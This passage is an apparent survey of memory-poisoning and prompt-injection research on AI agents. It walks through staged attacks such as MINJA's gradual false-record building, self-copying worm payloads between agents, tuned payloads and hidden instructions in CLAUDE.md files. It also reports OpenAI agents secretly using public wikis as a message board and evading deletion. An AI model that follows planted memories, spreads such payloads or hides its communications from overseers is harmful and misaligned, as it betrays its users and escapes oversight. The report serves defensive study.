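| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.3% | 96.4% | 76.8% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.4% | 51.8% | 42.9% | 75.0% |

An agent that runs on a schedule often sends the user no message, which helps explain the higher background rates. In the foreground, MiniMax-M2.5 saved nearly every planted memory but tended to include its reasoning in the reply, so in most cases the user could have seen the attack. Zhang and colleagues expect these accidental disclosures to become rarer as models get better at keeping their reasoning out of replies.

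Hand-written versions of the attack never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the training clearly mattered. A model's good result in one study is also weak evidence that it will resist other attacks. Sonnet saved only 6.5% of the action memories in the sleeper-memory study, but 52% to 73% of those in MemGhost's emails. The studies also used different targets and agent software, so the better payload may not explain the whole gap. The emails also worked on systems that the researchers had not trained against, with full success in 82.1% of background tests on Hermes and 85.7% on OpenClaw with Mem0 in place of its own memory files.

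When the request to check the inbox also asked the agent to report what it had done, full success on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the planted memory in 67.9% of cases, so asking for a report mostly exposed the attack instead of preventing it. A user who skimmed the report and did nothing would still have an agent with a poisoned memory. With Sonnet 4.6, full success fell only to 23.2%.

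### How closely the tests match real use

All of these rates apply only once the agent has read the hostile text, and most also require the user to ask about the relevant subject later. None of the four studies estimates how often these conditions are met. But a saved memory remains available over many sessions. If one session in ten touches the relevant subject, and sessions are independent, the probability of at least one such session among twenty is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

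The test material is largely artificial. In the sleeper-memory study, language models wrote the target memories, most of the later requests and the files in the agent's workspace. Some of the action memories contain raw network addresses or commands that a cautious model could easily find suspicious, and a real attacker might choose something subtler. WhisperBench's selection of cases, by contrast, favours the attack. Zhang and colleagues began with 200 cases and kept only the 108 in which the planted memory changed GPT-5.4's behaviour when placed directly in OpenClaw's store. This suits a study of how an email can plant a memory, but it removes many cases that would have failed at the last stage.

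Because the stages were tested separately, Sonnet 4.6's 60% usage rate describes a situation the model would seldom be in. For their main later-session results, Pulipaka and colleagues asked each model directly to save the target memory, and used another model's version if it refused. Sonnet saved only 56.5% of the action memories even when asked directly, so many of its usage tests involve memories it would not have saved. The researchers had a good reason for using this method, since Sonnet saved too few planted memories to measure the later stages properly.

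Language models also did most of the judging. In the sleeper-memory study, the automated judge agreed with human reviewers on 97.5% of the agent-action cases. Agreement was lower for conversations, at 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because it is harder to tell whether a memory has influenced an answer. The study counted any visible influence as use. Across all behaviour tests, GPT-5.4 showed some influence in 21% of cases and strong influence in 16%, so a stricter threshold would reduce the measured effect but not eliminate it.

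The largest uncertainty concerns the software around the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tried to imitate each company's product, partly from leaked system prompts, and then tested models in other companies' setups. GPT-5.5 saved 97% of planted memories in the ChatGPT-style setup, 3% in the Claude-style setup and 1% in the Gemini-style setup. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 36% in the Claude-style setup and 77% in the ChatGPT-style one. One likely reason is that the ChatGPT-style setup shows the document as unlabeled plain text, which makes planted words hard to tell from the user's own. A small error in an imitation could therefore change the results a lot. The choice of memory manager also mattered. Five candidates saved between 24% and 64% of the planted memories, and the main results come from the most permissive one.

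To check their results, the researchers repeated some attacks on the companies' real websites, with 25 cases on each. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the target memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. The researchers had chosen attacks that already worked in their own tests, so these numbers measure how often laboratory successes carry over to the products, not how often attacks succeed in general. Gemini sometimes said it had saved a memory when none appeared in the user's list.

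## Experiments on memory designs and stores shared between users

Most of the experiments above planted a memory and then tested one later request. In daily use, an assistant may retrieve the planted text many times, act on it in some sessions and write new memories that repeat it. Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to follow this process over many sessions and compare five memory systems.

### One poisoned tool result

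MemoryDojo takes its tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and covers office work, travel, banking and Slack. Yang and colleagues joined the tasks into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. An agent might create a calendar event from some emails in one session, write a packing list in the next and delete the largest file on a drive in the third. Every session starts with a fresh context window and any retrieved memories. When the session ends, the harness passes a record of it to the memory system.

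The attacker acts only once, by adding a payload to the result of one tool call, such as the text of a document the agent opens. In most runs this happens in the first session. The attacker wants the agent to send a certain email or Slack message, recommend a certain hotel, or transfer $10 to a certain account, all of which are easy to check.

After the poisoned session, a judge model searches the memory store for the payload. It counts exact copies, rewordings and fragments, so "stored" is a generous measure. The retrieval rate is the share of all later sessions in which the retrieved memories contain the payload. The action rate is the share of those sessions in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. In later sessions the payload can act only through memory, so multiplying the two rates gives the share of all later tasks that the attack affected. For the memory system Letta, with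 a payload tuned to it, the result is

0.7221 × 0.6406 = 0.4626, or 46.26% of later tasks.

The storage rate does not appear in this product, because the retrieval rate already counts runs in which nothing was stored as failures.

A second model tuned the payloads for each memory system by revising them over several rounds, using practice tasks separate from the benchmark. Tuning raised the share of affected tasks in all five systems. With Letta, the original payload affected 15.30% of later tasks, about a third of the share that the tuned payload affected.

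### How the five designs differ

The table gives results for tuned payloads on sequences that stay within one kind of work. GPT-5.6-Luna ran both the agent and the memory system.

| System | What it keeps | What it returns to the context window | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on, if retrieved | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | A note for each session, linked to related notes | Up to 5 notes, including linked ones | 97.85% | 93.37% | 47.13% | 44.01% |
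| Graphiti | The text of each session, and a graph of people, things and the relations between them | Up to 10 facts about relations | 100.00% | 30.61% | 30.41% | 9.31% |
| Letta | Core memory, conversation history and an archive | All of core memory, plus up to 5 results each from the history and the archive | 95.70% | 72.21% | 64.06% | 46.26% |
| Mem0 | Facts that a model extracts from each session | Up to 20 facts | 77.42% | 71.65% | 29.33% | 21.02% |
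| Memora | Extracted facts, search cues and session text | Matching facts, plus the session text linked to them | 98.92% | 92.81% | 32.07% | 29.76% |

Graphiti stored the payload in every run, but the agent acted on it in fewer than one in ten later tasks. Graphiti keeps the full text of a session, but its search returns short facts from the graph instead. In a banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the store held the payload word for word, and none of the facts returned for the next request included it.

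A-MEM and Memora can return large parts of the original session, so the payload came back in more than 90% of later sessions. Memora can also return the payload through a harmless memory. In one example, the search matched only harmless facts, but one of them linked to the poisoned session, and Memora added that session's text to the context window.

Many attacks on Mem0 failed at the start because the extracted facts left out the untuned payload in almost 40% of runs. Tuning the payload reduced that to 23%.

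Letta's core memory is a set of short text blocks that enter the context window in every session, whatever the user asks. In one run, the attacker's email instruction reached a core block in the first session and was still there before the twentieth. This persistence may explain why attacks on Letta tended to succeed in either almost all later tasks of a sequence or none. The agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 51% of Letta sequences, and in 46% of all later tasks. With A-MEM, it did so at least once in 71% of sequences, but in 44% of all later tasks.

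Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about memory designs with a separate benchmark, also called *MemPoison*. Across ten agents, stores that kept text in intact chunks were the most vulnerable. Summarised notes weakened the attack somewhat, and stores of extracted facts were more resistant because they broke the payload into pieces.

These comparisons cover whole products, which differ in what they keep, how they search and how much they return. MemoryDojo did not vary these features one at a time, so its results do not separate their effects. The ranking also depends on the model. When Yang and colleagues reused the same payloads with GPT-5.4-mini, the share of affected tasks fell to 4.94% for Letta and rose to 48.66% for Memora. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta supplied the payload in every later session, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of them. Graphiti had the lowest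 share with all four models tested, so its advantage is the firmest result in the comparison.

### When the payload makes copies

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways a payload can stay in use. In persistence, the memory system retrieves an entry that it wrote or changed during the poisoned session. In propagation, it retrieves a payload from an entry that it wrote or changed later.

Suppose a payload contains an instruction to copy a certain address on invoices, and the memory system saves it as a preference. A week later the agent retrieves the preference and sends an invoice to the address. The record of that session now shows the agent following the practice, and the memory system may save it as a second entry. In MemoryDojo, such duplicates come from what the agent did or wrote, or from the memory system revising an older entry, because the benchmark removes retrieved memories from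 the session record before saving it.

Among the A-MEM sessions that retrieved the tuned payload, 37% retrieved only the original entry, 13% only later entries, and 50% both. Deleting the original would therefore have left at least one copy in 63% of those sessions. On Letta, sessions almost never retrieved later entries without the original, but 53% retrieved both.

Across the five systems, tuning raised the average share of sessions with later copies from 28% to 50%. Agents also acted on retrieved payloads more often. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching memories make an instruction look like an established practice. That is plausible, but causation could also run the other way, since an agent that acts on a payload more often leaves more records of doing so.

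### Memory that is already full

The runs above began with an empty memory, as a new user's would. To imitate a longer history, Yang and colleagues loaded each system with an average of 48 earlier conversations, containing about 500 messages, before the poisoned session. They ran each of the 31 sequences that mix all four kinds of work once for each of the four attacker goals, making 124 runs per system. These results should be compared with those for the same mixed sequences without the earlier conversations.

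| System | Retrieved: empty start | Retrieved: with history | Later tasks affected: empty start | Later tasks affected: with history | Sequences affected at least once: empty start | Sequences affected at least once: with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99% | 37.98% | 8.24% | 4.66% | 46.77% | 31.45% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% | 5.32% | 2.73% | 1.54% | 25.00% | 12.90% |
| Letta | 55.66% | 7.94% | 14.29% | 0.00% | 37.90% | 0.00% |
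| Mem0 | 38.02% | 19.38% | 6.43% | 2.58% | 32.26% | 21.77% |
| Memora | 74.42% | 44.18% | 8.44% | 5.32% | 60.48% | 45.16% |

Even when the memory starts empty, these rates are far lower than when all the tasks are of one kind, because a payload about bank transfers, for example, rarely fits a request about hotels. With Letta, the attack affected 38% of later tasks in the payload's own domain and 6% of tasks in other domains.

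The earlier conversations weakened the attack in every system, mainly because the system could retrieve them instead of the payload. Once A-MEM or Memora had retrieved the payload, the agent acted on it about 12% of the time, with or without the earlier conversations.

Letta changed the most. It still stored the payload in 96% of runs, but seldom retrieved it. Yang and colleagues think existing memories affect what Letta promotes to core memory and how it summarises new material. Another test was consistent with this explanation: when they delayed the payload to the middle of a single-domain sequence, the share of affected tasks fell from 46.26% to 6.65% for Letta, but rose slightly for Mem0, from 21.02% to 25.00%. An always-visible memory block may therefore be most dangerous when a user has just started using the assistant.

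Letta may still be vulnerable when its memory is full, despite the zero result, because the tuning process started each practice run with an empty memory. An attacker who practised on full ones might do better. Low rates per task can also hide serious harm, since an attack such as a bank transfer may need to succeed only once. With Memora and a full history, the attack affected about one task in 19, but the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 45% of sequences.

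### Records that other users retrieve

MemoryDojo, like the experiments on single planted memories, concerns one user's store. A poisoned entry can reach other people if users share a store, because one person's session may retrieve records left by another's. It can also spread between separate stores if the users' agents copy the text from one to the next.

AgentPoison (2024), an early attack on agent memory, required the attacker to write records directly into the store and place a trigger phrase in later requests, neither of which an ordinary user can do. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether someone could poison a shared store just by using the agent normally. Their attack is called MINJA.

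The agents in this study save each request together with the reasoning that answered it. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar past records and uses them as worked examples. The attacker wants every question about one item, such as patient A, to produce the answer for another, patient B. The attack builds up a false example in stages:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds several statements which lead to the conclusion that A's data is now filed under B.
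2. The agent accepts this. Its reasoning begins with the false link between the patients and continues with B's data. The store saves the question and the reasoning together.
3. The attacker asks again with one statement fewer, and repeats this until none are left. Each time, the agent retrieves its own earlier records and follows their example.
4. The store now holds a normal question about A with reasoning about B. When a doctor asks something similar, the agent retrieves this record and makes the same substitution.

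Retrieval depends on similarity, so the gradual shortening makes a record more likely to be retrieved. A record that still contained the attacker's odd statements would resemble a doctor's question less closely.

Dong and colleagues tested a medical records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each setup, they chose nine pairs of items to swap and used 10 or 15 attack questions per pair, mixed with 30 or 50 harmless requests. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions and 76.8% of victims' later questions produced the intended false reasoning. The rate for victims' questions ranged from 57.0% for swapped patients to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated requests barely changed, except for the question-answering agent, which dropped by ten percentage points.

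These figures apply only to agents whose users share a memory store. Dong and colleagues argue that such designs are common because an agent needs many examples from different people. They also cite a ChatGPT setting called "Improve the model for everyone", but that setting is about training future models and does not let one user's session search another's memories.

### Whether MINJA survives realistic conditions

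The harmless requests in Dong and colleagues' main tests never mentioned the victim's item, so the false records had little competition. In January 2026, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, by Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, tested a health records agent whose store would be shared by hospital staff and already contained some correct answers.

With an empty store, the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 62% of attempts, close to the rate for swapped patients in the original study. When Sunil and colleagues added six correct records, two of them about the victim, the success rate fell to about 6%. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 53% to zero, although that agent still accepted almost all of the false instructions.

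The defence weakened when the agent retrieved more records at a time. GPT-4o-mini gave the wrong patient's data in 6% of attempts with three records, 20% with five and 38% with ten. The attacker was sending four questions by then and there were six correct records, so retrieving ten may have meant retrieving the entire store.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system, with perhaps millions of records, would be very hard to attack this way, but their evidence is thin. They tested 50 wordings of the attack on one pair of patients and one victim question. They used two to four attack questions, where Dong and colleagues used 15, and they measured similarity by counting the letters that differ between two questions instead of comparing meanings. The number of correct records about the same patient may also matter more than the total size of the store, and a patient admitted yesterday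 has few such records, even in a large hospital.

In their own test of a busier store, Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100. The success rate of attacks that swapped patients fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. The rate for swapped medications fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and the rate for shopping hardly changed. They suspect the patient rate dropped sharply because the patient questions were short and alike, which let records about other patients crowd out the false ones.

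Both studies are consistent with the MemoryDojo results, in which harmful memories were retrieved less often when they competed with harmless ones. The studies also help explain why MINJA rarely changed the answers of the financial agent described earlier. MINJA's headline average is best read as the rate for a memory store with few relevant, correct records.

Other attacks have relied on similarly favourable conditions. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) point out that Zombie Agents, an attack delivered through web pages, works only if the agent stores the same payload hundreds of times, so a memory system that removes duplicates would stop it.

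### Text that makes agents copy it

When users have separate stores, a payload can still spread if it causes each agent to send it to others. Security researchers call a program that spreads this way a worm. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes a text version for email assistants, named Morris II after a 1988 internet worm.

Their assistant stores incoming mail and retrieves related messages when it drafts a new one. The hostile email contains text meant to override the model's usual behaviour (j), an instruction to copy the whole payload into the output (r) and a harmful task (m). If G is the model, the attack needs

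G(… j, r, m …) → … j, r, m, p …

where p is the result of the harmful task, here a list of private details from other emails. The output contains everything that was in the input, so the recipient's assistant can store it and repeat the process. The private details go to whoever receives the email and not to the attacker.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on the mailboxes of 20 Enron employees, which became public after the company collapsed. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails for each draft, about one reply in five contained both the copied payload and private data. In a separate test, they assumed that every assistant retrieved the payload. Copying then succeeded more than 90% of the time for the first 11 steps, and 40% to 80% of the time by the twentieth step, depending on how many emails the assistant read.

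The researchers wrote the email assistant themselves and ran every experiment in a laboratory, mostly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now long out of date. They examined the assistant's drafts but did not test whether people would send them. The copied payload appeared in the draft as a visible block of strange text, which many users would probably notice. An agent that sends messages without review removes that obstacle. Payloads can also spread through coding agents. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration that spread between coding assistants through code repositories.

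### Worm tests on 2026 agents

The largest recent test is *AgentWorm* by Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), which used unmodified OpenClaw. The researchers infected one agent by hand and let it talk to another in a shared channel. A trial counted as a success if the second agent wrote the payload into AGENTS.md, ran the attacker's command after a restart and then passed the payload on in response to a routine message. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5.

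Recommending a hostile skill succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for sending the payload directly and 51% for sharing a web page. In chains of up to five further agents, skills spread the payload through an average of 4.8 agents and direct messages through 3.0. Direct messages spread it less far because each agent reworded them and the instructions became vaguer, whereas a skill or web page stays the same however many agents recommend it.

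Some agents refused to run the harmful command but still passed the payload on. Kimi-K2.5 wrote the payload to its file in 65% of trials, passed it on in 55%, and ran the command in 48%. A defence that blocks only harmful commands would not stop these agents from spreading the payload.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues also project how the worm might spread among 40,000 agents. If each agent meets five others per round, an 84% success rate gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections for every infected agent. They assume the figure of five meetings, and also that strangers' agents would trust each other as much as the agents in the test did.

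Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, report that their worms spread across three agent frameworks without changes to the payload for each one. They tuned their payloads to survive summarising and rewording, which had weakened direct messages in AgentWorm. They have withheld the names of the frameworks and the detailed results while the developers work on fixes, so readers cannot compare their success rates with those in the other studies.

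*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies text that persuades agents to adopt an idea or perform an action and then to recruit others. One experiment used a team of six coding agents working on the same project. Enthusiasm for protecting whales spread through a team running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a belief in AI supremacy spread through one running on Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the supremacy message. Since the whole team would normally belong to one owner, the experiment shows text spreading between agents but not between users.

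Their other experiment more closely resembles spread between users. Agents with separate files met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, so the payload could survive only in a file. Most infected agents had saved it in SOUL.md, a file that OpenClaw-style agents load into the system prompt in every session. These agents infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that had saved the payload in another file. When agents in the second group failed to pass it on, it was usually because they never mentioned it again.

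If such text has probability p of infecting each agent it reaches, the number of infections grows when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. That means at least two others when p is 55% and at least six when p is 17%.

Ideas also changed as agents passed them on. A message about American dominance turned into a remark that the agents depended on their Linux computers. The payloads that lasted included an instruction to copy them word for word, which also made them easier to recognise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on even payloads with harmless content, because it treated self-copying text as harmful in itself. A false fact about a user needs no such instruction, which may be why the same model saved more than half of the memories that MemGhost's emails tried to plant.

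Infection rates fell when the agents had tasks to do or believed they were on social media, and fell most when their instructions included a short warning about self-spreading ideas. With the warning, the payloads stopped spreading, even after the researchers tried to develop new ones to overcome it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Their method of developing payloads failed there, partly because reposts and unrelated posts diluted the message. They achieved moderate spread with Gemini 3 Flash only by adding an ordinary malicious script. As soon as an agent ran it, the script overwrote SOUL.md, and the copying no longer depended on persuading the model.

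## What has been observed outside the laboratory

In most of the attacks described so far, researchers acted as both attacker and victim. Evidence of how other people use these channels comes from email traffic, scans of the public web and malware reports. In another case, AI agents left text for each other with no attacker involved.

### Buttons that ask an assistant to remember a company

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using prompt links for advertising. Over 60 days, its security researchers reviewed AI-related web addresses in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts meant to change an assistant's memory in a company's favour. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries. Microsoft calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning.

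Most of the links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites, but some arrived by email. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt to summarise the page. The prompt also contained an instruction, not mentioned on the button, to remember the company as a trusted source or as the one to cite on its subject in future conversations. The most aggressive prompts included advertising copy, with product features, for the assistant to memorise.

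All the companies were real businesses, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. They worked in fields such as finance, health, law, software, marketing and recipes, and one sold security products. One prompt promoted a web address easily confused with that of a well-known site. Microsoft also warns that many of the websites have comment sections, so an assistant that has learned to trust a site might also trust what strangers post there.

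Companies can use existing tools instead of writing these prompts themselves. CiteMET, a free package on the code-sharing service npm, provides ready-made buttons. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* names a second tool, AI Share URL Creator, which produces a link with one click. Both are advertised as search engine optimisation for language models, a way to get a website cited more often in AI answers. The use of the same tools probably helps explain why the prompts are so alike.

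Microsoft counted attempts, not changed memories or recommendations. A link can change a recommendation only if someone clicks it and the assistant then writes, retrieves and uses the planted memory. Microsoft did not measure how often any of this happened. The one saved memory it shows comes from a demonstration with an invented productivity website, and its story of a finance chief who signs a costly contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. Microsoft adds that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported in Copilot.

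The number of distinct prompts is also a poor guide to how many people saw them, because one prompt might appear in a single email or in a million. Email traffic does not include the buttons people click while browsing. The researchers looked for attempts to influence memory, so their count probably leaves out links that only tell the assistant something false and flattering about a company.

The earlier experiments suggest where these attempts might fail. Saving the memory may be fairly easy, since a direct request worked well on GPT-5.4 even when it came from a document, and a prompt link makes the same request in the user's name. However, ChatGPT and Copilot now appear to restrict automatic sending, so the user may have to send the prompt manually, with its text visible on the screen.

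Changing a recommendation may be harder. Xie and colleagues rarely got agents to favour a particular option, but the users in their tests had stated requirements. A saved preference could influence the answer more when someone asks only which invoicing tool is best, without stating any requirements.

### Two more companies with such buttons

Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, a later report from a web security company, describes two more cases on live websites. The first involved a company that sells software for obtaining website visitors' consent. Without asking for that consent, the summary buttons on its blog told assistants to record the site as a source of expertise. In the second case, a company that sells web security software invited visitors to ask an AI for a second opinion on how it compared with its competitors. The prompt behind its Grok button told the assistant to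 rely only on the company's own page and to save the company as a trusted source.

Reflectiz distinguishes these links from ones that only ask a leading question about a product, which it considers aggressive marketing. The distinction is sensible because a leading question affects one answer, while a saved memory can affect many.

Reflectiz does not report how many sites are affected or measure changes to saved memories. It says the prompts run immediately in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's protections against automatic sending. It also sells a service that looks for such links. An independent test would be fairly easy. Researchers could click each link from a new account, check the saved memories and ask a relevant question in a new chat. They could then compare the answer with one from an account that never opened the link.

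### Injected instructions on public web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) counted injected instructions on the public web. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about eight pages in a million. The pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample.

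Searches of Censys and Shodan, which index internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. The table groups them by aim. Some instructions have more than one aim, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Typical request | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | Return random numbers or endless text | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect data | Do not reuse personal details or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
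| Identify AI bots | Include a certain word in the reply | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Ignore the current task and do something else | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve a reputation | Promote a product or write only a positive review | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract data | Reveal the system prompt or a secret | 13 | 10 |

Much of the prompt injection observed outside the laboratory comes from website owners objecting to programs that copy their pages. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed 81% of the instructions. Fewer than 2% were in comments and other user posts, where Tenable put its payload in the ChatGPT demonstration.

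Page counts can exaggerate how many people are involved, because one operator can put the same instruction on every page of a site. For example, 540 pages that claim to be the authoritative source on their subject all belong to one host. Across the collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions.

The instructions also tend to stay online. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive and found that 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injected instruction. An assistant that revisits a page can therefore encounter the same text again.

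### How often models followed these instructions

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models. Each model summarised the page containing each instruction, and received the page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Closed-source models followed the instruction in 5 of 800 runs.

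Plain text was riskier, probably because it removes the page's code, which can show a model that a passage is hidden from human readers. Pages in some formats that kept the code were too long for certain models' context windows, so failed runs account for part of the lower rate in those formats. In six runs, a model pointed out the injected instruction and followed it anyway.

These rates are much lower than those in the memory experiments, where researchers often tuned the payload. Most of the web instructions are fixed phrases not written for a particular model. The models also had to produce only a single summary, so the tests do not show whether an agent would save the instruction or act on it with its tools.

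The scan can miss instructions in images, in languages other than English and on pages that require a login. It can also miss instructions that a website shows to AI agents but hides from Common Crawl. For memory poisoning, the biggest gap is the list of search phrases, many of which tell a model to drop its current task. A page that asks an assistant to remember a company, or that states a false fact, may contain none of these phrases. The choice of phrases also helps explain why 99% of the confirmed instructions try to override the model's task.

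### Whether the instructions are becoming more dangerous

Google ran similar scans on several Common Crawl snapshots. Detections of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the underlying numbers, so the increase may be from a small base. It found many pranks, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away. Some of the promotional text appeared to come from an automated marketing tool. Google found few attempts to steal data and no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

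In a March 2026 report based on data from its security systems, Unit 42 describes 12 cases of injected instructions on live web pages. Instructions on one page directed AI agents to send $5,000 to a certain account, and those on another directed them to delete a database. Instructions on a spa's website asked for only positive reviews. On a page selling supposed military glasses at a false discount, Unit 42 found 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement.

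Unit 42 ranks each case by the harm its author apparently intended, because it has limited information about which attacks work. An instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if almost no agent would follow it. Data destruction accounts for 14.2% of Unit 42's detections, and requests for irrelevant output account for 28.6%. Google also found commands to delete a user's files, but it considered its example unlikely to succeed and thought most injection authors were experimenting or playing pranks. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which the advertising trick worked on a deployed system.

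Unit 42's percentages describe only the pages its systems detected, and Unit 42 does not report how many there were. None of its categories covers writing to an assistant's memory. A page that wrote a false preference to memory could be counted under another category, such as promoting a website, or go undetected.

### Signs of criminal use

TrapDoor, a campaign that the software security company Socket reported in May 2026, is a clearer case of criminal intent. The attackers uploaded malicious packages to three public code registries to steal cryptocurrency keys and other secrets from developers. According to Expert Insights' *TrapDoor Crypto Stealer Targets AI Developers in Coordinated Campaign*, they also planted altered CLAUDE.md files and .cursorrules files, the equivalent for the coding assistant Cursor. They wrote the added instructions in invisible, zero-width characters, so a developer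 could open the file and miss them.

The instructions presented the theft as a routine security scan. Because coding agents reread these files, the change could outlast the package that delivered it. Removing a package from a registry does not correct files already on a developer's computer.

Notebookcheck reports that the attacker also proposed adding the files to three well-known AI projects, LangChain, LangFlow and BrowserUse, to see whether the changes would pass code review. If a project accepted the files, anyone who opened its code with an AI assistant could be exposed. The proposals show that the attacker wanted to reach other developers through shared files, but they are not evidence that anyone was harmed that way.

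Socket called the technique experimental and said it might not work reliably with every model and tool. Earlier tests by Gadgil and colleagues partly support that caution, because Claude Opus 4.7 never followed the planted rule that would have exposed a private key. Scans of public registries cannot measure how often coding agents follow planted files, and they cannot find such files in private projects.

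Criminal attacks on an assistant's persistent memory, as opposed to project files, seem rare so far. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, told IT Pro in November 2026 that attackers do not yet use the technique broadly and that most examples come from researchers (O'Flaherty, 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*). Microsoft, by contrast, describes promotional memory poisoning as already widespread. Both may be right, because the companies in Microsoft's study were trying to win customers, not to steal anything.

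Kasabji's assessment is an expert opinion, not a count of incidents. It is consistent with the low sophistication that Google found, but outside observers would struggle to see a successful attack. A false memory may look like an ordinary preference, and the user may never connect a bad recommendation with a page they read weeks earlier. The available evidence is therefore better support for saying that attacks are not yet often seen than for saying that they are not yet common.

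### OpenAI agents and a public wiki

Text can also pass between sessions without an attacker. DseWiki is a little-used German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters on September 4, 2026, that OpenAI agents had begun using it as a message board in May (*Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). Independent researchers, including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents.

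The agents were separate instances, but any that opened a wiki page could read what others had saved there. The wiki therefore worked as a shared memory, which OpenAI had apparently not intended. A moderator began deleting pages in June, but the agents made backup pages, so deleting a page did not necessarily remove its contents.

At first the evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was circumstantial. About half of them used names that suggested a connection with the company, and much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI.

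OpenAI confirmed the incident after the Reuters story and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. It also promised a framework for reporting such incidents. The European Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI but did not say when.

Within days, researchers had found more sites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes nearly 30 edits on a chemistry teacher's wiki between May and July and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports likely agent activity on a total of 14 or more sites. It cautions that most of the finds were small, many lacked independent confirmation, and researchers had not traced most of the new sites to a company.

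Nolan compares the wiki with a separate case in July 2026, when the OpenAI agents that breached the AI platform Hugging Face used a company file-sharing service as a message board. OpenAI later brought in researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the breach.

Outside researchers can find only what agents leave in public, and they recognise it mainly by unusual names and repeated phrases. They would miss agents that wrote less conspicuously, and they cannot see private storage such as the package service in Check Point's demonstration. The number of edits measures how much the agents wrote, but not how many others read a given message or acted differently because of it.

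## How well poisoned content can be detected

A defender can look for poisoning in the link a user clicks, the content an assistant reads, the memory it is about to save, or the whole collection of saved memories. Whoever runs the model can also examine its internal activity, and an agent's later actions may reveal attacks that earlier checks missed. Each of these detectors has a detection rate, which is the share of attacks it flags, and a false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items it flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a detector can catch every attack by flagging everything.

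### Suspicious links

Prompt links are easy to search for because the address contains the prompt. Microsoft published three search queries for companies that use its security software, covering links in emails, links in Teams messages and links that users clicked. Each query selects addresses whose domain contains an assistant's name, such as copilot, chatgpt or claude. It then decodes the text after "q" or "prompt" and looks for any of seven words: remember, memory, trusted, authoritative, future, citation and cite.

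In real email traffic, Microsoft found a link that told the assistant to summarise a page and remember an event-planning service as the leading platform in its field. The search would catch this link because the word "remember" is enough to trigger a match.

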